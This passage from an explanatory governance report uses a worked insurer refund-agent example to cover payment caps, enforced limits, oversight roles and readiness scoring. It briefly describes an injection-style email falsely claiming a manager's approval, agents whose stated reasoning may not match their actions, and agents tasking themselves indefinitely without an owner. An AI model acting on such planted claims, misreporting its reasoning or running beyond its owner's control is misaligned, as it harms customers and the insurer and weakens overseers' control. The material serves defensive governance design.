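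The saving depends on picking the right tenth of refunds for a person to check. IMDA recommends human checkpoints for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and suggests that users may add their own. Every refund is hard to reverse, so testing for irreversibility alone would send all 600 to a person. The insurer could instead require human approval for refunds above €100, for customers who changed their bank details in the past month, and for a second refund on the same policy. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should apply these rules, because an agent that has misunderstood an email may also misjudge the refund's risk.

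With a cap of €100 on each of the other 540 refunds, the agent could still pay out up to €54,000 a day, so the insurer should add a daily cap of, say, €20,000. It should also cap the total for each customer, or someone could get a large refund by splitting it into smaller ones.

| Version of the agent | Most it could pay wrongly in a day without a person's approval | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|
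| Pays any refund by itself | Everything in the refund account | None |
| Pays up to €100 a time and €20,000 a day, and asks about the riskiest tenth | €20,000 | 2 hours |
| Has read-only access and prepares refunds for staff to pay | Nothing | 20 hours, at two minutes each |

The caps lower the impact rating but not the likelihood, since the agent is just as likely to misread an email. The insurer could lower the likelihood by, for example, replacing free-form emails with a cancellation form. Read-only access reduces the impact much further, but brings back the 20 hours of work. The capped version is the best of the three if the insurer can afford to lose €20,000 on a very bad day. If that exceeds its risk appetite, it can lower the daily cap and have staff handle any refunds beyond it.

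The TrustX rubric has no score for a payment with a cap, so a cautious assessor would still give the agent a 3 for action authority. Read-only access would reduce that score to 1, but the agent would remain in Tier 3 if the assessor counted bank details as regulated data. To move it to a lower tier, the insurer would also have to hide those details from the agent, for instance by giving it a reference number that only the payment system can match to an account.

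### Enforcing limits in the system

A cap lowers the rating only if the agent cannot exceed it. The insurer could write "never refund more than €100 without approval" in the agent's instructions, or it could set the payment system to reject larger refunds. If a customer's email claims that a manager has already approved €5,000, an agent with only the written instruction might issue the refund. A limit in the payment system would block the refund even if the agent tried to issue it.

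IMDA prefers limits set in the system to limits written as instructions, especially for riskier actions, and it takes the same view of approvals in OpenClaw. It adds that different users tend to write different instructions, whereas a limit in the system can apply to everyone in the same way. When the steps of a procedure must follow a set order, IMDA also considers it more robust to build that order into the workflow than to describe it in a prompt.

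Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, tightly restricts its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent can use and the maximum total it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything it doesn't allow. The agent receives reference codes in place of salaries and bank details, so an attacker who tricked it could not make it reveal that data. Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, though, and most companies could get much of the benefit from ordinary payment limits and narrow permissions.

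Limits like these cannot stop a wrong action that is within the rules. If the insurer's agent refunds €80 to someone who is owed €30, the payment system will accept it. Some risks are also too vague for a fixed rule. IMDA gives the example of harmful content, which takes so many forms that another model may be better at detecting it. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

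An assessor should therefore check which limits the system enforces before giving credit for them. Hsu and colleagues describe a case in which policy allows an agent only to read data, but the agent's credential also lets it write. They would record the conflict and then test what the agent can do. Until someone fixes the credential, the insurer should rate such an agent as one that can write.

Enforced limits also help when an organisation has many agents. The American bank BNY says that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, which is too many agents for any committee to assess one at a time. Hsu and colleagues propose assessing the platform first. The platform would set a maximum level of autonomy, use software to block certain kinds of action and keep each session away from data it isn't authorised to use. Each agent would still need its own assessment, but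 that assessment could rely on the platform's limits. However, one fault in the platform would undermine the assessment of every agent built on it.

### Common rating errors

Assessors sometimes rate the model or the product instead of the use, which would give the same rating to an agent that summarises invoices and one that pays them. Rating by type of agent causes a similar problem, because agents of the same type can need different ratings. For example, TrustX puts a typical knowledge assistant in Tier 2, but moves it to Tier 3 if it remembers users between sessions and works with regulated data.

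A second error is to overlook what several low-risk tools or agents can do together. Hsu and colleagues give the example of three agents that together carry out a transaction none could complete alone. One retrieves data, another prepares the transaction and a third submits it. At the insurer, a customer service agent might be able to update bank details but not make payments, while the refund agent can pay only the account on file. A fraudster could persuade the first agent to change the account, then cancel the policy and wait for the second to pay.

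TrustX gives a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it. If both agents were in Tier 2, the pair would be too, and the rating would not reveal this problem. The assessor has to follow the whole path from a customer's message to the payment and rate what could happen along it. Here, a delay of a few days between a change of bank details and any refund would remove most of the danger.

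Teams may also split a use to keep each part in a lower tier. The refund team could register one agent that calculates refunds and another that sends them, then describe the first as advisory and the second as only carrying out instructions. EY's *Six steps to enhance agentic AI governance* recommends assessing the entire system, whether it has one agent or several. But EY would also let the developer of a simple document assistant declare that the assistant does nothing high-risk, while a system that approves payments would get a full assessment. This saves time on harmless agents, but it also gives a team in a hurry a reason to understate its agent's risk. Khoo and colleagues would have a central team check and audit what developers declare.

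A team may have reasons to split a task between agents other than avoiding scrutiny. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one that can do everything, and separate permissions can make an attack harder. The insurer should give the refund team credit for the split only if the second agent makes its own checks. If the second agent pays whatever amount the first sends, the insurer should rate the two as a single agent that can make payments.

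## Dividing the work among risk managers, engineers and business users

For the refund agent's daily cap of €20,000 to work, someone has to decide that the insurer can afford to lose that much in a day, someone has to build the cap into the payment system, and someone has to notice when the agent reaches it. If each of them assumes that a colleague has tested the cap, it may go untested and not work. An assessor needs to find out who does each task and whether they have the knowledge and authority to do it.

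### What each group answers for

In IMDA's example, four groups share the work. Leaders, from board members to department heads, set the goals for agents and decide which uses to permit, what data agents may access and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams write the minimum security rules and regularly attack the agents to find weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the usage policies and report faults.

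This list leaves out risk and compliance staff and internal auditors, so in an organisation that copied it unchanged, only the security team would have the job of challenging the people who build the agent. The list also doesn't make one person accountable for each agent. Either a department head or a product manager could take that role, and if something went wrong, each might blame the other.

In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, partly solves both problems. Four groups share responsibility for its system, which drafts the research and analysis sections of internal reports. A user chooses the sections, and three agents, working mostly in sequence, retrieve the source material and write a draft from standard templates.

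The use case owner confirms that the business needs the system and that the use is appropriate, and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. The technology risk management team helps assess the risks and advises on controls, such as access rights and which data sources to connect. PwC's AI Factory builds and maintains the system, including its prompts and guardrails. It also watches for changes in the underlying model and manages updates so users don't have to. Subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

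This split is sensible because the owner remains accountable after taking the risk team's advice, and people who know the subject make the final check. However, it suits a system that only writes drafts. The insurer's refund agent pays about 540 refunds a day that nobody reviews first, so most of its work would have no specialist reviewer. The insurer would have to give that duty to someone else, such as an experienced clerk who checks a sample of refunds after payment. The case study also doesn't cover who can switch the system off or what internal audit does, though PwC may deal with both in its wider governance framework.

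### One agent from proposal to retirement

The table shows how the insurer could divide the work on its refund agent, with the head of customer service as the use case owner.

| Stage | Who decides | Who does the work | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The owner, within the uses that executives permit | Refund staff describe the job, including the awkward cases | Risk staff compare the proposal with the risk appetite |
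| Rating | The owner | Engineers list the agent's tools and permissions, and refund staff estimate what mistakes would cost | Risk staff challenge the rating, and security staff look for ways to attack |
| Building | The owner sets the payment caps | Engineers build the caps, using the security team's templates | Someone outside the building team tries to exceed the caps |
| Launch | The owner, or an executive if the possible loss is above the owner's limit | Engineers supply test results and train the refund staff | Risk staff confirm that every unsolved problem has an owner |
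| Daily use | Refund staff approve or reject the riskiest tenth of refunds | Engineers monitor the agent, and refund staff report faults | Risk staff examine a sample of payments |
| Change | The owner for new powers, engineers for minor fixes | Engineers make and test the change | Risk staff reconsider the rating if the agent's powers grow |
| Incident | Anyone on duty can stop the agent, but only the owner can restart it | Engineers find the cause, and refund staff contact customers | Compliance staff work out whom the insurer must notify |
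| Retirement | The owner | Engineers revoke the agent's credentials and keep its logs | Security staff confirm that the access has gone |

The owner needs to know what a wrong refund costs, how many the department could absorb, and which customers would suffer most from a delay, but doesn't need to understand how a language model works. Engineers can't be expected to know these facts about the business, nor can the owner be expected to know whether the agent's payment key also opens the claims database.

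The board is not in the table because it shouldn't decide on individual agents, except perhaps the riskiest. It approves the risk appetite, which executives use to set the owner's limit, and it should be told about serious incidents. Internal audit is also left out, because auditors who approved the launch would later have to audit their own decision. They should instead choose for themselves when to examine the agent, and then follow a few refunds through every stage.

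Risk staff and the owner will sometimes disagree about a rating. The owner has a budget and a deadline, and usually wants the lower rating. The insurer should decide in advance which executive settles these disputes, or the more persistent side will tend to win.

### How engineers handle risk in practice

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on the risks of agents they were building. Before the interview, each developer marked which agent risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas were relevant to their product. During the interview, they ranked five of those risks, chosen at random, and explained their ranking.

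The developers mostly ranked risks by how a failure would affect the product. Fourteen considered the quality of the agent's work, 13 considered whether people would use it, and 12 considered how bad a failure in live use would be. Eleven considered regulation, and nine considered the priorities of clients or the business. One ranked the risk of an agent exploiting users' trust low because it came later on the product's road map. Broader harms, such as lost jobs and damage to users' privacy, ranked below product and business risks, although 14 developers worried about agents leaking personal or proprietary information.

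Developers also tended to rank a risk higher if they did not know how to fix it, and lower if the fix looked easy. This makes sense when allocating research time, but it could lead a team to leave a simple fix undone for months. Risk staff can help by asking for the easy fixes first.

Even when developers took a risk seriously, they had reasons to put off dealing with it. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering cost of building and maintaining controls, and nine mentioned time pressure. Fifteen said some risks belonged to other teams or fell outside their own job. One said he could make the agent as reproducible as possible, but beyond this "it's basically the organization's responsibility". Another team's agent relied on a tool with a security weakness, but the team that owned the tool did not consider fixing it a priority.

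Lee and colleagues then asked each developer to draw a bow-tie diagram for one risk their team had tried to reduce. The diagram shows the parts of a register entry, with causes and preventive controls to the left of the risk and consequences and protective controls to the right. For the refund agent, the risk in the middle would be an overpayment. A misread email would be one cause, with a cancellation form as the preventive control, and a large loss would be one consequence, with the daily cap as the protective control.

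Many of the controls in these diagrams worked by making the product less agentic. Fifteen developers restricted how freely the agent could adapt, for example by fixing its possible actions or the format of its answers. Eight limited its tools or how it could use them, seven required people to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier or narrower goals. One team replaced its adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. Other teams added a second model to check the first, but 17 developers worried that controls like these could be as inconsistent as the agents themselves.

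Lee and colleagues present this as a tension, because companies build agents to act freely and developers then remove that freedom. The drawback is real, and one developer observed that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is. But for an organisation deciding whether to trust an agent, a less agentic product is often better. For example, the refund agent is no less useful when ordinary code does its arithmetic.

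The agent's owner should decide how to trade usefulness against risk. An engineer who removes a tool for safety may make the agent useless to the refund team, while one who keeps it to meet a deadline may expose the insurer to a larger loss than its leaders have agreed to accept. In both cases the engineer has made a business decision, probably without realising it. Engineers should instead explain to the owner what each limit would prevent and how it would make the agent less useful.

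All 35 developers came from one company, and they were probably more aware of risk than most because they had already worked on it. The counts include only people who raised a subject in conversation, so they probably understate how many would have agreed if asked directly.

### Gaps between the roles

Engineering teams usually assign risk by component, so the team that wrote the payment software owns its faults. Iyer argues that this leaves parts of an agent without an owner and proposes naming an owner for each of five "surfaces". Each owner would have a warning sign to watch for and the authority to act on it. The proposal would apply to the refund agent as follows.

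| What needs an owner | What could go wrong | Warning sign | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool's behaviour | The payment tool starts reading amounts in cents as euros | The tool's effect differs from its description | Disable the tool or return to an earlier version |
| The whole chain of actions | Each step is allowed, but together they pay a fraudster | The agent takes a sequence of steps outside its purpose | Stop the run |
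| The boundary with another team's system | The accounts system treats "73% likely to have cancelled" as a definite yes | The agent's output varies more than usual | Correct the records on both sides |
| The model version | A new version misreads more emails | The quality of its work falls | Return to the old version |
| Unannounced changes | Someone edits the agent's instructions without telling anyone | Software detects the edit | Freeze the agent until someone has reviewed it |

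The third row is the easiest to overlook, because neither team would find anything wrong with its own system. The refund agent's 73% was an honest estimate, and the accounts system received a number in the usual format. Iyer wants the two teams to name a joint owner for the connection between their systems.

Five failure scenarios were poorly covered in Iyer's model of a team that builds and runs agents. Naming owners for the first three surfaces left none of them poorly covered. Iyer assumed from the start that those owners were missing, so this result does not show how often real teams lack them. Three engineering managers whom Iyer consulted recognised nearly all of the scenarios, but that is a very small panel. The 15 IBM developers who placed risks outside their own responsibility are better evidence that the problem is common, at least in one large company.

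Another gap, which Iyer calls an authority gap, appears when the person who is accountable for an agent cannot stop it. Suppose the refund agent starts overpaying on a Saturday morning. The head of customer service gets the alert, but only the platform team, which doesn't work at weekends, can withdraw the agent's payment key. With a cap of €20,000 a day, the insurer could lose €40,000 by Monday.

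Governance practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that they feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to use the kill switch. The insurer can address this by giving the owner and the staff on duty a stop button that works without an engineer. Stopping refunds for a few hours does little harm, so junior staff should be able to do it without getting into trouble. IMDA also advises having systems block an action by default when its approvers are unreachable.

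The insurer could restore last week's version of the agent in minutes, but its customers would still have the wrong refunds and its accounts would still record them as correct. Someone needs the job of finding and correcting every affected record, and the engineers who restored the agent may well assume that the finance department is doing it.

Risk staff can also be given a duty they cannot perform. Suppose the refund agent's logs consist of thousands of lines of tool calls and reference numbers, in an engineering tool that the risk team cannot open. The team instead gets a monthly summary from the engineers it is supposed to challenge, and could keep approving the agent for a year without examining any individual refunds.

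The risk team needs to understand the log as well as have access to it. The log should include, in ordinary words, the customer, the amount, the rule the agent applied and the person who approved any exception. At least one member of the risk team should be able to follow a refund from the email to the payment. That person should rely on what the agent did rather than on the agent's account of its reasoning, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain its actions.

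### Employees as part of the control system

Organisations often describe an agent as safe because an employee oversees it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu asked 17 software developers who regularly used coding agents at work what overseeing them involved. The developers said they set limits and standing instructions before giving an agent a task, planned the task with it, sometimes watched it work, and reviewed the result.

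The developers put a lot of effort into planning and reviewing, but they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some were very careful reviewers, and one read and approved every line. Many also relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
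- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

The last shortcut is the most worrying because people check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit".

Reviewing also became harder as developers wrote less of the code themselves. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size because she had not written the code and barely understood it. When an agent corrected a mistake, developers often felt they had to review everything again, since the fix might have changed something else.

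The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair. If experienced engineers with good tools can't examine everything, a refund clerk with 60 cases to approve probably won't either. An organisation should design the clerk's job to allow for this, for example by showing the customer's email, the policy and the proposed amount on one screen.

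#### Knowledge and training

Reviewers need to understand both the agent and the work it does. When an agent proposes a refund, an experienced clerk would notice that the customer had made a claim before cancelling and might be owed less, but a temporary worker might see a polite email and a plausible amount and approve it.

IMDA recommends teaching staff what an agent can do, how it commonly fails and when they should not use it. Training works best when it covers the particular agent's failures. X0PA, a recruitment software company, teaches recruiters that its agents can misinterpret unusual career paths and may evaluate candidates with little history less reliably. The insurer could show its clerks an email that mentions two policies, and another that falsely claims a manager has approved the refund. Workday, which makes finance and HR software, gives users factsheets that include what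 its agents cannot do, such as make hiring decisions.

Business users can also contribute before the agent exists. Ant International, a payments company, is trialling a tool in which staff describe a task in plain language and the software proposes the steps. Domain experts and compliance officers can correct those steps before the software turns them into code. A refund clerk, for example, could point out a missing step while it is still easy to add. This review doesn't replace testing, because people often forget to mention the exceptions they handle by habit.

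#### Reporting faults

Clerks are often the first to see an agent make a mistake, but they may correct it without telling anyone. If ten clerks each correct the same mistake once a week, each may decide it isn't worth reporting, while the agent makes it hundreds of times in the refunds that nobody reviews. The approval screen should therefore record every correction and let the clerk add a reason in a few seconds.

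People are also less likely to report a fault if they expect to be blamed for it. The IBM developers disagreed about who is to blame when an agent fails. One described an agent as a tool and suggested that "the office worker is to blame" if it doesn't work well, while another thought it wrong to fire an employee for an agent's mistake. The insurer should settle this before launch. A clerk who followed the procedure before approving a refund shouldn't be punished because the agent misread the email, but a clerk who approved 60 refunds in two minutes should have to explain why.

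#### Losing the skills to do without the agent

An agent can also make its reviewers worse at their jobs. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents take on or help with 2,078 job tasks. In 21.3% of the scenarios, workers' skills and oversight gradually declined, and 97% of those involved agents that assist workers rather than replace them. Most described people who stop questioning the agent's output.

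These harms are imagined, so the study does not estimate how quickly skills fade. The percentages also depend on the model and its instructions, which asked it to consider how people interact with agents. Forty-five workers rated a sample of the scenarios from their own occupations as plausible, with an average score of 4.03 out of 5. The study is still a good reason not to assume that an agent is harmless because a person makes the final decision.

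IMDA treats skill loss as a risk to business continuity, since staff may no longer know how to do a critical job when the agent fails. If the refund agent were unavailable for a five-day week, staff would have to handle the 540 refunds a day that it normally pays on its own. At two minutes each, that is 90 hours of work over the week. The work would actually take longer, because two minutes was the time staff took to check a refund the agent had already prepared.

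The insurer could have each clerk process a few refunds a week from start to finish without the agent. This takes up some of the time the agent saves, but it keeps the manual procedure up to date and lets new clerks learn the job. IMDA points out that agents tend to take over the entry-level work that new staff would otherwise train on. Without that practice, in a few years the insurer might have nobody able to judge the difficult refunds it still sends to people.

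### A central AI office or responsibility in the business units

Large organisations also have to decide whether one central office should govern all their agents, or whether each business unit should govern its own.

The best argument for a central office is that it can see and do things that a single department can't. It would notice that the motor and home departments have built agents with the same fault. It can employ a few specialists that no department could afford alone. Several IBM developers described skipping controls to meet product deadlines, which a central office has less reason to do. It can also enforce the same rule everywhere. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes, but does not test, putting rules on authorisation, approvals and data protection in one shared service that every agent must obey, instead of building them into each agent. The insurer could then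 lower its refund limit once and have the change apply to every agent that pays customers.

The best argument for giving business units responsibility for agents is that they know the work and bear the losses. A central office is unlikely to know that a late refund matters more to a customer who has just lost a job, or that cancellations surge in January. A central office can also become a bottleneck. Spending an hour on a review for each of BNY's 20,000 agent builders would take one person more than ten years. Teams that face a long queue may stop declaring their agents. If a central office approves everything, managers can also come to see risk as that office's responsibility.

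Oversight can be uneven when business units have most of the control. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a multinational with more than 50 largely independent units. A responsible AI charter applied to all of them, but head office was still developing ways to check compliance. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others measured only performance. Adoption depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts. Units often had no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and they could deal with an incident without telling the others. More than half of the AI systems in use had been developed jointly with the group, so a fault that one unit fixed could easily have remained in several others.

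Researchers from Stanford and the luxury group LVMH recommend three layers of governance: minimum standards for the whole group, a central team that supplies tools and training, and local units that apply the standards and report incidents. They advise head office to "prioritize visibility over control", meaning it should know where the units use AI and how they evaluate it, without supervising every detail. The researchers relied on interviews and documents and had no access to the code or the underlying data. They looked mainly at systems such as product recommendations and sales forecasts, before agents were common.

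That advice suits a sales forecast, which a manager reads before ordering stock, but it is too weak for an agent that can make payments, because the money may be gone before head office sees a problem. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues' three layers are still a good starting point for agents, provided the central team can also enforce a few limits and stop any agent in an emergency.

At the insurer, the central office would keep the agent inventory, issue identities and set the maximum that any agent may pay. The customer service department would decide what its refund agent is for, choose and train the reviewers, and set lower caps if it wanted them. A company with five agents could reasonably leave nearly all of this to one central team. A group with dozens of subsidiaries would have to leave more to them, but each should still report its incidents to the centre, because another subsidiary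 may be running the same agent.

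## Scoring the organisation's readiness

The insurer could rate its refund agent correctly, give it a capable owner and still be unready to run ten more like it. Ratings and role assignments cover one agent at a time, but staff training, identity management and incident response must serve every agent the insurer runs. An organisation judges this wider capacity by answering questions about itself and scoring the answers. Several published instruments supply the questions, though some measure how fast a company could adopt agents rather than how well it could govern them.

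### Readiness to adopt and readiness to govern

Microsoft's *Agent Readiness Framework* defines readiness as the ability to "design, deploy, and integrate AI agents effectively and at scale". Respondents say how strongly they agree with 25 statements, five for each of five pillars: business strategy, business processes, technology and data, culture, and security and governance. The governance pillar covers roles, executive sponsors, safeguards, monitoring and testing. None of the 25 statements concerns stopping an agent or repairing the damage it causes.

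Some answers that raise the score can also indicate greater risk. A company scores higher if its employees enthusiastically create new agents and if its data is accessible across teams. Both make it easier to put agents to work, but the company then has more agents to find, and each one can leak more data.

Microsoft weights the answers by their statistical correlations, so a statement's weight doesn't reflect how much harm a weakness could cause. It then ranks companies against each other. "Achievers", the top group, are at or above the 70th percentile for both strategy and execution. About 30% of companies would count as high on each measure even if they all governed their agents badly. A company could also drop out of the top group without changing anything.

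Microsoft separately suggests measures that are easier to verify, including the percentage of agents with complete records in a central inventory and the percentage that passed a formal intake review. The target for both is 100%. An assessor would learn more about governance from these two figures than from the questionnaire, although the figures cover only the agents the company has found.

TDWI's *Agentic AI Readiness Assessment* (2026), from a research and training organisation for data professionals, covers governance slightly more explicitly. It scores a company on five dimensions: the organisation, data and context, technology and engineering, governance and risk, and operations and learning. The company also receives an overall score, and the scores place it at one of five stages from "Not Ready" to "Ready to Operationalize".

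TDWI stresses that this is "a readiness assessment, not a maturity model". It checks for the foundations a company needs, even if the company doesn't run agents yet. But its five ordered stages also form a scale of levels, so the distinction matters less than the wording suggests. For the insurer, the governance score would be more useful than the overall score, because good data and skilled engineers could raise the overall score without any improvement in governance.

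### Instruments that concentrate on governance

OWASP launched its Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model in June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the model compares the type of agent an organisation has deployed with the maturity of its governance. The magazine lists six types, ranging from unapproved tools to multi-agent and federated systems.

| Type | What it means | Example at the insurer |
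|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Staff adopt AI tools without approval | The clerk's home-made agent |
| AT1 | The vendor fully controls an assistant | A writing assistant in the email software |
| AT2 | An AI platform uses the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code | A search assistant for policy documents |
| AT3 | Staff configure an agent without writing code, and it acts on real data | An agent that a manager sets up to sort claim forms |
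| AT4 | An agent writes and runs code | The engineers' coding agent |
| AT5 | The organisation builds its own agent | The refund agent |

The magazine also lists four levels of governance. At Level 0, the organisation doesn't recognise that agents carry risks of their own. At Level 1, it runs pilots without defined limits on autonomy. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner and human involvement in high-impact decisions, but monitoring is only periodic. At Level 3, the organisation monitors its agents continuously, can pause them with kill switches and turns its policies into rules that software enforces.

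A green cell means the governance suits the deployment, a yellow cell means security and governance teams may not see everything, and a red cell means the organisation shouldn't be running the agent that way. An organisation in a red cell can invest in controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. Periodic monitoring would probably be too slow for a refund agent that makes 540 unreviewed payments a day, so the insurer would have to reach Level 3 or limit the agent to preparing refunds.

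This approach is useful because it ties the governance an organisation needs to the agents it runs. However, the types mostly describe who builds and controls an agent, which is a poor guide to the harm it could do. For example, an in-house agent that summarises meetings is AT5, while a coding agent that can change live systems is AT4. The insurer should therefore use the grid alongside its use-case ratings.

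A single governance level can also be hard to assign. The insurer might have a kill switch, which belongs to Level 3, but lack the list of AI software components that OWASP expects at Level 2. Scoring each area of governance separately would show both facts.

Acharya's Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model is broader, with five levels and twelve governance domains. It builds on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already keeps records for either can probably reuse many of them. So far, only Acharya's own simulations support the model.

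Sure's AGL-1 is smaller and more concrete. It has seven questions, on inventory, identity, policy, provenance, memory, agent control and observability. Each comes with examples of a weak and a strong answer, as in these four domains.

| Domain | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Permissions apply mainly in the application's user interface | Systems check permissions whenever an agent retrieves data, uses memory or calls a tool |
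| Policy | Policies exist as documents and training material | Policies produce decisions while the agent runs, such as allow, deny or escalate |
| Provenance | Teams rely on partial logs and screenshots | Linked records show the sources, model, policy, tools and approvals behind an action |
| Agent control | Agents inherit broad permissions, and approvals are informal | Each agent has its own identity, tool limits, approval gates and transaction limits |

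Sure suggests scoring each domain from 0 to 3. A 0 means a capability isn't visible, a 1 means it is documented but manual, a 2 means it works in selected systems, and a 3 means the whole company can reuse it. The insurer would score 2 for agent control if it built a payment cap only for the refund agent, and 3 if a shared service capped every agent that makes payments.

These examples make it harder to give flattering answers, because "we have a policy" is explicitly a weak signal. But the questions are mostly technical, and none covers whether reviewers have enough training or time. Sure presents AGL-1 as a reference model rather than an empirical benchmark, so there is no evidence that a company scoring 3 has fewer incidents than one scoring 1. AGL-1 is still the best of these instruments to borrow questions from, and the OWASP grid is the best for deciding how high an organisation needs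 to score.

Several of these sources come from people or organisations with commercial interests. Microsoft sells software for building agents, and TDWI uses the email addresses of people who register for its assessment to send offers from selected vendors. Ariel Fogel, who co-led the OWASP report, works for Pillar Security, an AI security company. These interests may influence which weaknesses a questionnaire brings out and which remedy seems to follow, though they don't make the questions bad. A company can avoid some of this influence by borrowing the questions and scoring the answers itself.

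### Collecting the answers

An assessment needs a scope and a target before anyone answers its questions. The scope lists the agents, connected workflows and teams the scores cover. If an insurer leaves out the agents in its suppliers' software, a high score for identity doesn't apply to those agents. A company with many agents can start with the most advanced ones and the riskiest work, as John Sotiropoulos of OWASP recommended at a launch covered by Infosecurity Magazine. He warned that busy teams cannot use large volumes of constantly changing guidance.

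The target is the score the insurer needs for the agents it runs or plans to run. Leaders should set it before they see the results, because a disappointing score can make a lower target look reasonable. They don't need to aim for the top score in every domain, and Sure gives the same advice. A company whose agents only draft text has little reason to pay for round-the-clock monitoring.

Broad questions lead organisations to overrate their readiness. For example, almost any manager could agree with Microsoft's statement that the organisation has safeguards for the safe and responsible use of AI. The insurer would learn more by asking who would notice if the refund agent began overpaying at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, how soon, and what they could do about it.

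Risk staff, engineers and business users should answer the same questions separately. In a joint meeting, the most senior or most technical person tends to decide the answer, and a refund clerk is unlikely to contradict the head of engineering. For example, the insurer could ask each group to score, from 1 to 5, the company's ability to stop the refund agent within ten minutes at any hour.

| Group | Score | Reason |
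|---|---|---|
| Risk staff | 4 | The incident policy requires it |
| Engineers | 3 | They can do it, but only on weekdays |
| Refund staff | 1 | Nobody has told them whom to call |

The average score is 2.7, which suggests that the control is half finished. The reasons for the scores are much more informative, because they show that the insurer has a working switch but refund staff lack the authority to use it. Giving those staff a stop button would fix this in a week, but a manager who saw only the average might commission a new policy instead.

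A disagreement doesn't always reveal a fault. If the engineers were thinking of the claims agent and the clerks were thinking of the refund agent, both scores could be right, and the insurer should record them separately. If the groups understood "stop" differently, the assessor should reword the question and ask again.

#### Evidence for each answer

*The CASE Framework*, which proposes its own maturity model for agents, requires documents as evidence, such as permission settings or the records of a shutdown drill, and treats any capability without them as absent. Assessors can use interviews to locate documents but not to replace them. Two assessors score each area independently on a five-step scale, then review the evidence together if their scores differ by more than one step.

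The rule guards well against wishful thinking, but it treats a missing record like a missing control. Naik and colleagues handle this better in their scale for released agents. They lower an agent's level if the evidence shows that it fails a requirement, but report a range of possible levels if they could not check. The insurer could likewise record "1 to 3, drill records not found" and give someone a fortnight to find them.

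Scores for a whole organisation may also be less stable than they look. Naik and colleagues examined maturity, readiness and governance models for agents and found none that reported how well assessors agree on its levels. In their own trial, they used language models as judges. 27 of 30 agents kept their level when the models judged the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed.

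People assessing a company work differently from language models reading code, so these figures don't apply directly to them. But the figures are a good reason to list the documents each assessor read, since a better score next year might only mean that someone found better documents.

### Averages, minimums and gates

Suppose the insurer finishes its assessment with a score in each of seven domains. A 1 means it has no evidence to show, and a 5 means a control covers every agent and staff test it regularly.

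| Domain | Score | What the assessors found |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4 | Every agent has its own credentials |
| Runtime controls | 4 | The payment system enforces the caps |
| Tools | 3 | Engineers have reviewed the permissions of most agents |
| Oversight | 4 | Staff approve the riskiest refunds |
| Incident response | 1 | There is no plan, and nobody is on call at weekends |
| Compliance | 3 | Records are complete for about half the agents |
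| Workforce | 4 | All reviewers have trained on the agents they check |

The mean is 3.3 and the minimum is 1. A board that saw only the mean would probably conclude that the insurer was doing fairly well. But if the refund agent began overpaying, the areas with high scores would only partly protect the insurer. The caps would limit the loss to €20,000 a day, but nothing would limit how many days it continued, so ten days could cost €200,000. The well-trained reviewers might not notice, because most refunds never reach them.

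Averaging the domain scores works when strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Taking the lowest score is better when one weak domain can cause serious harm whatever the others score. The choice affects what a company fixes first. Suppose the insurer could either raise incident response from 1 to 3 or raise identity and oversight from 4 to 5 each. Both options add two points and so raise the average equally, but only the first can raise the lowest score.

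| | Mean | Minimum | 0.6 × minimum + 0.4 × mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.3 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Incident response rises to 3 | 3.6 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Identity and oversight rise to 5 | 3.6 | 1 | 2.0 |

The mean rises equally in both cases, so a manager aiming for a better average would have no reason to prefer the first option and might choose the cheaper one. The last column uses the formula from *The CASE Framework*, which normally applies it to four areas scored from 0 to 1. The formula gives most of the weight to the weakest area but still distinguishes between companies with the same lowest score.

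*The CASE Framework* sets the weight at 0.6, but its data cannot show that this is the right value. The paper scores 35 company deployments from public documents, and each scores zero in at least one area. Because the minimum is always zero, the formula reduces to a fixed fraction of the mean, and the deployments would rank in the same order with any weight below 1.

A score that depends so heavily on the weakest area also magnifies mistakes about that area. In a worked example in *The CASE Framework*, an organisation scores 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which gives an index of 0.375 and places it at Level 1. If the lowest score were one step higher, at 0.50, the index would be 0.55 and the organisation would be at Level 2. Assessors who differ by a single step don't have to review the evidence together, so they could place the whole organisation at different levels without having to resolve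 the difference.

Adding domains makes it more likely that at least one score is too low. If each domain had an independent one-in-ten chance of being scored too low, at least one of seven scores would be too low about 52% of the time. With twelve domains, as in Acharya's model, the figure would be about 72%. Assessors should recheck the lowest score before anyone acts on it.

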